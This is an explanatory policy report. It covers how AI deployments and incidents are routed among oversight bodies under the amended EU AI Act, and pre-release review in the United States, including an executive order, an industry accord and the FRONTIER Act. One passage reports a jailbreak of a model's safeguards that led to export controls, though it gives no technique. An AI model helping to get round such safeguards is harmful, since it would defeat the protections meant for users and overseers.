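# Routing high-risk AI deployments and incidents to better-resourced oversight bodies

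## What does it mean to route an AI case to a better-equipped overseer?

Routing an AI case means sending it from the body that would normally review it to one that can review it better, or bringing that better-equipped body in to help. A routing rule determines where a given case goes. Governments that regulate AI tend to do so through several bodies. Product safety regulators, data protection authorities, bank supervisors, government laboratories and accident investigators may all have a role in overseeing an AI system, but they differ widely in what they can find out about it.

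Referring cases to a better-equipped body is much older than AI. A family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, who in a well-run system sends the patient back with a letter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the modern American version to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission and staffed it with experts because judges and legislators lacked the speed and expertise to deal with railway rates.

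### Deployments and incidents

AI cases reach an overseer as either deployments or incidents. A deployment is an AI system that is in use or about to be used, and the overseer has to judge whether it is safe and lawful. When something has gone wrong, the case is an incident, and the overseer has to establish what happened and keep it from happening again. An authority can plan its review of a deployment months ahead, but incidents come without warning. The developer may replace the faulty version of the system within days, and people may remain in danger while officials work out whose case it is.

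An invented example shows how a deployment and an incident can overlap. In 2029 a software company begins selling hospitals a triage tool that reads nurses' arrival notes in the emergency department and ranks waiting patients by urgency. It works well for a year. Then it starts to rank some urgent patients too low, mostly older people with a severe infection but no fever, and one of them dies after five hours in the waiting room. The death is an incident, and the tool is still a deployment because forty other hospitals are using it that evening.

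The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, defines terms that fit this case. The definitions here come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The software company is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and places it on the market under their own name. The hospital is the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses the system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. The tool is a *high-risk AI system* because emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses; the category also covers safety components of certain regulated products. The tool may be built on a *general-purpose AI model*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many different systems. The Act's requirements for high-risk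 systems will apply by 2029, since they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Why authorities differ in ability

Under the Act, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market, ordinarily reviews the triage tool. To explain why the tool failed, the authority needs technical staff, computing power, access to the model and legal powers.

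Staff come first because somebody has to design the test. The company may have updated the tool, the hospital may have changed the form on which nurses write their notes, or a new care home may have opened nearby and changed the mix of patients. Telling these explanations apart takes people who understand both statistics and AI models. The Act obliges each member state to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and health risks, and to reassess those resources every year, but this does not ensure that such people are available. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's public list of national contact points for the Act had entries for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026, although the deadline had passed the previous August.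 The figure counts offices, not skills, so it is better evidence of delay than of incompetence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

The overseer needs computing power because the most direct test is to rerun the tool on thousands of past admissions, then change one detail at a time, such as the patient's age or the wording of the note, and see which changes move people down the queue. An ordinary office computer may be enough for a small statistical model, but a tool that relies on a large general-purpose model needs either specialised hardware or access granted by the model's developer.

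Access depends partly on the law. Osborne Clarke's text shows that market surveillance authorities have a right to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess the system's compliance and other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These rights apply to the provider of the high-risk system, which may be the wrong company in the triage case. If the tool relies on another developer's general-purpose model, that developer's latest update may have caused the death, and only the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The national authority could then have the complete file on the tool without the information that explains the death.

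Powers and skills also don't always belong to the same organization. A government laboratory may employ excellent engineers but have no authority to order a tool out of hospitals, while a regulator that can issue such an order may have no staff who can interpret a model evaluation.

Whether an overseer is better equipped depends on what the case requires. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025), which advises on how Ireland should organise its AI authorities, describes a trade-off. Spreading the work across sector regulators may give better access to sector knowledge but makes coordination harder, while a single AI authority can build up technical expertise that serves every sector and gives companies a single point of contact. In its survey of Irish regulators, the Health Products Regulatory Authority covers medical devices,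 the Health and Safety Authority covers lifts, and the consumer protection commission covers toys. For the triage tool, a medical regulator is probably better at judging whether the nurses could have caught the error, and an AI specialist at judging what changed inside the model. Whoever writes a routing rule has to guess which of those skills the hard cases will need.

### The four parts of a routing rule

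A complete routing rule has a trigger, a receiving body, a set of powers that move with the case, and a report back to the body that sent the case.

The *trigger* is the condition that activates the rule. It can be a fact about the system, such as who built it or what people use it for, an event, such as a death, or officials' judgement that they can't handle a case. Facts are easy to check in advance, but they only roughly indicate how difficult a case will be. Judgement can catch a case that nobody foresaw, but only if the weaker authority realises that it can't handle it.

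In the triage case, the natural trigger for routing is the patient's death. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to health that the system led to directly or indirectly. The provider has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, or ten if somebody has died. (For medical devices, the Act limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights, so harm to a patient would have to be reported under other law.) Reporting depends on somebody connecting the death with the queue. That connection is easy to miss, because older patients with severe infections die in good hospitals too, and the tool shows no error message when it ranks a patient twelfth instead of second. If a nurse notices the mistake and moves the patient up before any harm occurs, the event is not a serious incident and the duty to report doesn't apply, even though this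 near miss would be the most useful warning.

The *receiving body* should be a single, named organisation, or the file will be left between two offices with neither handling it. Identifying that organisation takes some work even in the simplest version of the triage case. If the tool counts as a medical device, the case belongs by default to the authority that already supervises medical devices, although a member state may designate another. If it does not, the case belongs to whichever authority the country has chosen for that listed use. A dispute over whether the tool is a medical device therefore also affects who investigates.

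Transferring a case does not automatically transfer the *powers* needed to handle it. An investigator of the triage tool would want the old version of the software, the logs for the weeks in question and, if the findings are bad, an order that takes the tool out of use. Without the right to demand these things, the receiving body has to rely on the company's goodwill or keep going back to the authority that sent the case. The EU's lawmakers addressed this by giving the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. To preserve evidence after a serious incident, the Act also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

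The *report back* is the easiest part to forget. The authority that gave up the case still has hospitals in its territory that use the tool, and it needs the findings to warn them and to recognise the next failure sooner. Reporting back also helps with democratic accountability. Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need expert agencies to manage complex technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to follow what it does. Caputo is writing about American administrative law, but the same worry applies to referrals between regulators. Requiring the agency that takes the case to explain the outcome to another authority that knows the case is a modest remedy.

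The details of a report-back rule can decide whether it works. When a provider reports a serious incident to the AI Office, the Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If the company is in Ireland and the patient died in Portugal, the Office must inform the Irish authority. The Office must separately notify the Portuguese authority before the Office restricts or withdraws the tool on the Portuguese market, but that may be much later.

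### Three strengths of routing

Routing rules also vary in how much power they take from the ordinary authority. The AI Act contains a strong, a moderate and a weak form, and each sends the triage case to a different place.

Exclusive competence is the strongest form of routing. Only one body may supervise a whole class of cases, so nobody has to decide case by case who will do it. In the EU, the AI Office has exclusive competence over, among other things, AI systems that use a general-purpose model where one company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. Suppose that the triage company also built the underlying model, and that the tool does not count as a medical device. The AI Office then supervises the company but not the hospital, because the EU's amending regulation leaves deployers outside the provider's group under national supervision. After a death, the AI Office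 would examine whether the company sold a faulty tool, and the national authority would examine whether the hospital monitored it properly. If the tool does count as a medical device, an exception applies and national authorities handle the whole case. Exclusive competence avoids disputes over jurisdiction, but when the exclusive body is busy, no other authority can act against the company.

In a referral, one authority asks another to take up a case, and the second may decline. Suppose the national authority investigating the hospital finds signs that an update by the company caused the misses. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the suspected infringement. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act or why it will not. If it acts, it must keep the national side informed of major developments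 and the outcome. Four months is a long time when the tool is ranking patients every night. The request must also go through the national contact point, and as of March 2026 most countries had not yet put theirs on the Commission's list. The procedure covers only systems that the AI Office already supervises, so a national authority cannot use it to hand over one of its own cases that proves too hard.

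In the lightest form of routing, the national authority keeps the case and gets outside help. For example, the triage company might be a small firm that built its tool on another developer's general-purpose model, in which case the AI Office has no exclusive competence. If the national authority cannot finish its investigation because, despite all appropriate efforts, it cannot get information about the model, it may ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, such as whether the developer changed the model in the week when the misses began. Member states may also consult a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Commission selects, and may have to pay for the advice. The weakness is that the national authority must know enough to ask the right question and understand the answer.

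### Risk tiers and routing rules

In the EU, the most dangerous AI systems often do not go to the strongest overseer, because a system's risk tier sets how strict the duties attached to it are, while a separate routing rule decides which body oversees it. Marcelin lists four tiers in the AI Act: unacceptable risk, which means a ban; high risk; transparency risk; and minimal risk. Much official effort goes into placing systems in the right tier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies and authorities decide whether a system is high-risk. The guidance on the listed uses alone runs to 148 pages, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. A provider can get a system out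 of the high-risk tier by showing, for instance, that it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that files scanned admission forms might qualify, but a tool that ranks patients by urgency would be hard to exempt because it influences who sees a doctor first.

In every version of the triage case, the tool is high-risk and the company owes broadly the same care in design, testing and monitoring. But the reviewer depends on whether the tool is a medical device and on who built the model. It is a medical device authority in one version, the AI Office in another and a general national authority in a third.

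The AI Office's exclusive competence also covers systems that are not high-risk. If a large developer builds a holiday-planning chatbot on its own model, the chatbot falls to the AI Office, which has specialists in general-purpose models, while a triage tool that counts as a medical device stays with a national authority that may have no such specialists. This division makes some sense, because the AI Office already supervises the developer's model and the medical authority already knows the hospitals. But it depends on who built the system and the model, which is at best a rough proxy for how much difference a specialist's review would make. A rule aimed directly at difficult and dangerous cases would need an estimate, for each case, of how much harm the specialist body would avert by taking it.

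## Which AI systems does the European Union move from national authorities to its AI Office?

The EU assigns an AI system to a national authority or the AI Office according to who built it and where it runs, not by estimating case by case how much harm a specialist body would avert. Lawmakers rewrote the rule, Article 75 of the AI Act, in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reproduces the official text in its online edition, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the start of the AI Office's exclusive competence to 2 August 2026.

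### The two triggers

The *same-developer trigger*, seen in the triage example, applies when one company or corporate group built both the general-purpose model and the system. The law calls such a group an "undertaking", which can include several companies under common control. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of remarks by 21 governments on a draft of the law, Poland warned that a developer might escape supervision by setting up a separate but fully dependent company to sell the system. The wording on undertakings closes most of that gap.

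The *platform trigger* covers any AI system that is, or is integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and already supervises them. The trigger applies even if the AI system does not use a general-purpose model and the platform did not build it. As the law is worded, the AI Office supervises a small firm whose product-ranking tool is integrated into a designated marketplace.

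Under both triggers, deployers outside the provider's undertaking stay under national supervision.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in the regulation's recitals, the preamble that authorities and courts use to interpret the articles (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*). Their main reason for the same-developer trigger was coherence. They wanted the body that already enforces the rules on general-purpose models to also oversee the products that developers build on their own models. Another reason was the "reach and impacts" of these systems.

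The reasoning for platforms is similar. Without the change, the Commission might examine a social network's recommendation system under platform law while a national authority examined the same system under the AI Act. Under the recitals, a review of the platform's AI starts with its existing risk assessments and audits, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Commission officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which weakens the argument that the change makes enforcement more coherent.

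### What stays with national authorities

Four exceptions return cases to national authorities:

- systems related to products that the safety laws in the Act's Annex I cover, such as medical devices, lifts and toys;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic management and the supply of water, gas or electricity (point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses);
- systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide;
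- systems for the administration of justice, such as a tool that helps a judge to research the law and apply it to the facts (part of point 8 of Annex III).

The list of exceptions grew as the law moved through the EU's institutions. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), excepted only Annex I products. The draft that governments commented on in February 2026 added critical infrastructure. Police, borders, finance and justice were added later.

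The recitals briefly justify the exceptions on the grounds that some fields already have sectoral supervision. Governments gave fuller arguments. The Netherlands feared that the AI Office would oversee some providers and deployers without expertise in their field, and that its inspectors could enter the premises of a police force or a court. Poland was concerned that supervising AI in public institutions could give the Commission access to sensitive records on millions of people, in areas that the EU's single-market rules don't otherwise reach. Germany objected to displacing established supervisors, particularly in finance.

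These governments got much of what they asked for, though not always in the form they wanted. The Dutch wanted whole areas of use to stay national, including public benefits, policing and migration. The adopted text keeps infrastructure and justice national as whole areas, but for police, borders and finance the exception depends on who provides the system. It makes no exception for public benefits or for systems meant to influence elections, which are listed with justice in point 8 of Annex III.

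All four exceptions apply only to the same-developer trigger. If a lender's credit check is part of a designated online marketplace, the platform trigger applies, and it has no exception for finance. No court has yet decided whether to read the rule this strictly.

### Four cases

In the simplest case, a model developer sells software, built on its own model, that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use and no exception covers it, so the AI Office supervises the developer. An employer that buys the software answers to a national authority. If the developer also uses the software to choose its own staff, the AI Office supervises that use too.

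Suppose a separate firm builds an identical tool on the same model. The AI Office still supervises the model, but a national market surveillance authority supervises the firm and its tool. If the tool wrongly ranks an applicant last, the harm is the same under either supervisor. If the model developer later buys the firm, the two become one undertaking, and supervision of the unchanged tool passes to the AI Office.

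A bank's credit-scoring system can fall under either the national financial supervisor or the AI Office. If the bank builds the system on another company's model, it doesn't meet the same-developer trigger, and the financial supervisor handles it by default. If the bank builds it on a general-purpose model that the bank trained itself, the system meets the trigger, but the exception for financial institutions keeps it with the financial supervisor. If the bank buys a finished system from a model developer, the developer is the provider and is not a financial institution, so the AI Office supervises the developer while the financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of the system. Germany had tried to prevent this by asking for credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance to have the same full exemption as Annex I products.

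The exception is similarly narrow for police. If a force uses an outside company's model to build software that weighs the reliability of witness statements, the software does not meet the same-developer trigger, so the force needs no exception. If the force buys the finished software from the model's developer, it is only a deployer, and the AI Office supervises the developer. The exception seems to matter only when the force itself counts as the provider and the model comes from the same source, which must be rare.

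The wording of the exception is also unclear. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", which concerns the supervision of financial institutions. This condition probably qualifies only the words about banks, since otherwise the exception would never apply to police and border authorities.

One safeguard partly addresses the Dutch and Polish concern. If the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system while investigating a developer, the national market surveillance authority must assist, so the AI Office would not examine a police force's records without national officials taking part.

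### How a case proceeds

Suppose in 2028 the Belgian authority checks an employer and finds signs that a model developer's hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. The authority can act against the employer but not the developer. To seek action against the developer, it sends the AI Office the reasoned request described earlier, which must also set out any harmful effects of the suspected breach. It then waits up to four months for an answer.

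Under Article 75a, an authority with "reason to suspect" a breach may also ask the AI Office to assess the matter. This request has no prescribed contents and no deadline for a reply. The law doesn't explain how it relates to the formal request. An authority that wants an answer by a set deadline would be wise to use the formal one. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint from any person.

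If the AI Office declines, the case does not go back to Belgium. The Netherlands had warned of this "regulatory gap", in which a national authority suspects a breach but cannot intervene. The AI Office must give reasons, which makes a refusal harder to hide, but no other authority supervises the developer under the AI Act. Belgium could still pursue the employer, and data protection and equality bodies would keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

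The AI Office can also choose whether to open an investigation. An earlier draft would have required it to open one whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, a news report on the negotiations, described how governments made investigations optional, and they remained optional in the adopted law. This discretion is useful to an office with more cases than investigators, but it means that a well-documented suspicion guarantees Belgium only an answer, not an investigation.

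If the AI Office takes the case, it can start with a simple request for information, which the developer may ignore, although a false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. Or it can issue a binding decision, which the developer can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. It can order the developer to give access to the hiring tool, explain how it works and preserve the relevant data. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors, and borrow investigators from a national authority if that authority agrees.

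National authorities have some role in the AI Office's inspections. The AI Office must inform the authority of the country where the company is situated before its officials enter business premises, copy records, question staff or seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. A national authority may also carry out an inspection on the AI Office's behalf, using its own national powers. Sweden had worried that such requests would compete with work its authorities had already planned. Under the adopted wording, national authorities "may" carry out these inspections, but they also have a general duty to give the AI Office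 necessary assistance.

The Commission originally wanted to define most of these powers later, in implementing acts it would adopt itself. Estonia objected that investigative powers and penalties are essential matters, which the EU treaties reserve for the legislature. The final law sets them out in Articles 75a to 75d and leaves the Commission smaller matters, such as practical arrangements for access to case files.

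Before it rules against the developer, the AI Office must send preliminary findings and explain what it intends to do. The developer can offer commitments, such as retraining the tool and testing it again on applicants with career breaks. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case, then reopen it if the developer breaks them or supplied misleading information. Otherwise, the AI Office can order the developer to comply and impose a fine. For most breaches by a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the developer still does not comply, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

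The AI Office may also reclaim the full cost of its work from the company, including staff time and technical resources, but only for instances of non-compliance. Fines go into the EU's general budget. The AI Office must notify national authorities before it restricts or withdraws the tool on their market, but they cannot veto this. It must publish its final decision, including the parties' names and the main content.

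Article 75 also covers checks before a product goes on sale. When a high-risk system within the AI Office's remit needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission has to entrust the testing to notified bodies, which are testing organisations approved by national authorities. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. Few systems will go through this, because the Act mostly relies on providers to assess themselves, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of how the Act fits systems that act with little supervision. Apart from regulated products, the systems under the AI Office that need an outside assessment are mainly biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. The developer of the hiring tool would certify its own product,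 and the AI Office would normally look at it only after it was in use.

### Who built it, or how dangerous it is

Germany objected during the negotiations that the rule would "arbitrarily change supervisory responsibility" because the rule depends on who developed the model rather than on the system's risk. The hiring cases support this objection, because the supervisor changes with the ownership of the software even though the risk to applicants stays the same.

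The Commission's best argument is that a fault in an AI product can come from the model or from the system built around it. If the hiring tool penalises parental leave, the cause may lie in the model's training or in the instructions that the tool gives the model. When one company built both, a single overseer can demand the records for both, and the company can't point two authorities to different causes. The Commission also expected central supervision to need fewer staff. In *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, it estimated that central supervision would take 53 full-time posts, against 117 if the work stayed with the member states. Germany, despite its objections, accepted that the change might reduce the load on national authorities, and it supported central supervision of the large platforms.

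The coherence argument supports having the AI Office supervise the developer's own hiring tool, but it doesn't justify leaving the separate firm's tool to a national authority. A fault in that tool may just as easily lie in the model, and a national authority is more likely than the AI Office to struggle to find it.

Assigning jurisdiction by risk would be difficult because officials often can't agree on how to classify an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI, in which nearly 40% could not be placed conclusively in one of the Act's risk categories. If jurisdiction depended on that judgement, authorities might spend months arguing over who should act, whereas company records usually show who built the system. Classification is even harder for AI agents, which can carry out many kinds of task with little supervision. An agent may rank job applicants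 one day and book travel the next, but under the developer trigger its supervisor need not change with each task. The exceptions bring back some of the difficulty, because deciding whether an agent is a tool for the administration of justice requires looking at its intended use.

The governments also disagreed about how far the AI Office's remit would grow. The Netherlands expected general-purpose models to become easier for small organisations to build, so that more and more systems would be built by the same organisation as their model. Poland pointed to the opposite trend, with a few large model providers dominating the market and most supervision moving to the European level. Either trend would give the AI Office more work. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, warned that "one bottleneck should not replace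 another" and welcomed the added powers on condition that they came with safeguards and resources.

The AI Office's independence is a further difficulty because the office is part of the Commission, which also aims to make the EU an "AI continent". When governments asked whether the office was independent enough for market surveillance, the Commission replied that it has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. That may be right in law, but it doesn't address the practical concern that an institution with an interest in the industry's success also decides which investigations to open.

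### What the AI Office can enforce now

The AI Office has had its powers since August 2026, but the duties that matter most in the four cases do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but those for hiring, credit scoring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the rules were delayed because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The Commission had proposed a flexible start date, which would have come sooner if it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, but lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

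The delay also affects duties elsewhere in the Act that concern high-risk systems. As the European Commission told governments in December 2025, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so these duties may formally be in force but bind nobody. The Commission's example was Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions. By the same reasoning, the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and the Office's role in assessments before sale are also suspended. If the model developer's hiring tool discriminates today, the AI Office already supervises the developer under the AI Act but cannot yet penalise poor training data or weak human oversight under the high-risk rules. Applicants have to rely on other law, such as rules against discrimination.

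The Act has prohibited a set of practices since February 2025, including most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new ban if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Under the routing rule, the AI Office handles an image generator that a developer runs on its own general-purpose model, or one inside a very large social network, while a national authority handles a "nudification" app that a small company has built on somebody else's model.

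Transparency rules also require providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, though the amended wording does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

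The high-risk rules will apply to a system lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged tool to new employers for years. Many of the systems the AI Office oversees run on models that their developers replace often, and the amended article does not specify whether replacing the model in an otherwise identical tool counts as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

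## Who reviews advanced AI systems before release in the United States and the United Kingdom?

Under the EU's rule, a company can usually work out which authority supervises its AI system, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national statute that requires developers to show a new model to a reviewer before release. Developers choose whether to give government testers access, and they sometimes agree because refusing would leave them worse off. Two bills in Washington would require outside review, but by different reviewers.

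### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Most of it deals with defending computer systems, but its third section sets out a way for federal agencies to examine new AI models. Three bodies must develop classified benchmark tests of a model's cyber abilities: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

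A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer can also agree with officials on these partners, which get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary, instead counts the 30 days back from public release, which would normally come later.

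The order contains no procedure for handling an objection from the NSA's testers, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. If testers found that a model could break into hospital networks and urged the developer to hold it back, nothing in the order would stop the developer from releasing it the next day. The White House chose this limit deliberately. King & Spalding quotes the White House as saying that it was not conducting AI model oversight, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

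The order specifies what triggers a referral and which body receives it, but it doesn't transfer any powers to that body. It also requires little reporting back. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" and have no duty to report to other regulators. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. While the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government examined a given model or what it looked for. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who later wrote one of the two bills, complained on the day of the signing that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI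 Executive Order* (2026)).

Because the order's threshold concerns cyber abilities, a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would not be "covered". The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role but does not name CAISI, the department's own centre for testing AI.

### What happened when the government objected

The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. Well before the deadline, senior officials asked the developer Anthropic to withdraw two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the request, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models.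 The administration then imposed export controls on both. Anthropic could not block foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it shut off public access for everyone.

White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak, and Commerce reserved the right to revisit the matter. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI had not planned any restriction, but it agreed.

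None of this followed the route in the order. The case began with a tip to the Treasury from another company's chief executive, and Commerce supplied the legal power. Anthropic's models were also already on the market, so the case was not a review before release. But developers now know that export controls may follow an objection from a government tester, and no published rule specifies when. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". OpenAI had an interest in those requirements, but a bipartisan group of House members also criticized the controls and asked Commerce for their legal basis.

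### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and has an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

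Companies become subject to review by signing the accord, and each hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. An auditor who objects reports to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so an auditor's objection does not legally delay a release. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

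The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards are agreed.

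How much an auditor learns will depend on access. In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Anthropic planned to offer them desks, badges and laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive quickly made a similar commitment. An evaluator working in the building could notice a problem weeks before launch that an auditor who only checks once a year whether the monitoring team exists would probably miss. The accord's wording allows either arrangement.

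### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

The first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), sorts developers by computing power, revenue and AI spending. It came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a *very large* one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

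Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a report on a new model when they deploy it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large ones would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. Only very large developers would need an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. The difference matters because a company with a bad plan can pass the audit by following it.

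If a very large developer hires a verifier, the verifier has a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It reports at least every six months to the company and, at the same time, to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has seven more to give its opinion on whether that is enough. If the verifier later learns something that overturns its earlier findings, it must submit a new report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident. The scheme covers models that the company uses only internally, which matters because a dangerous model can do harm before it is sold.

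The verifier does not approve models before release and can't block them. It assesses the developer on a regular cycle, so a new model may reach the public between two reports. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight.

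The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even for the company's own use. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing, the order can lapse sooner, seven days after the Secretary rules on the request. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. Companies that disobey face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision seems to respond to the June export controls, though an administration could try to get around it by giving a different reason for a restriction.

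Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, argues that no legislature can write good tests into law and keep them current, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving theirs. The bill therefore lets each licence applicant propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. However, developers choose their own verifiers and may prefer those that ask for fewer changes. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier spotted the fault and the developer ignored its advice. This threat is weaker when there are few verifiers, because revoking one licence could leave several developers without a reviewer. Victims of a disaster could add little pressure, because the bill lets them sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

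### The American AI Security Act: review by the NSA

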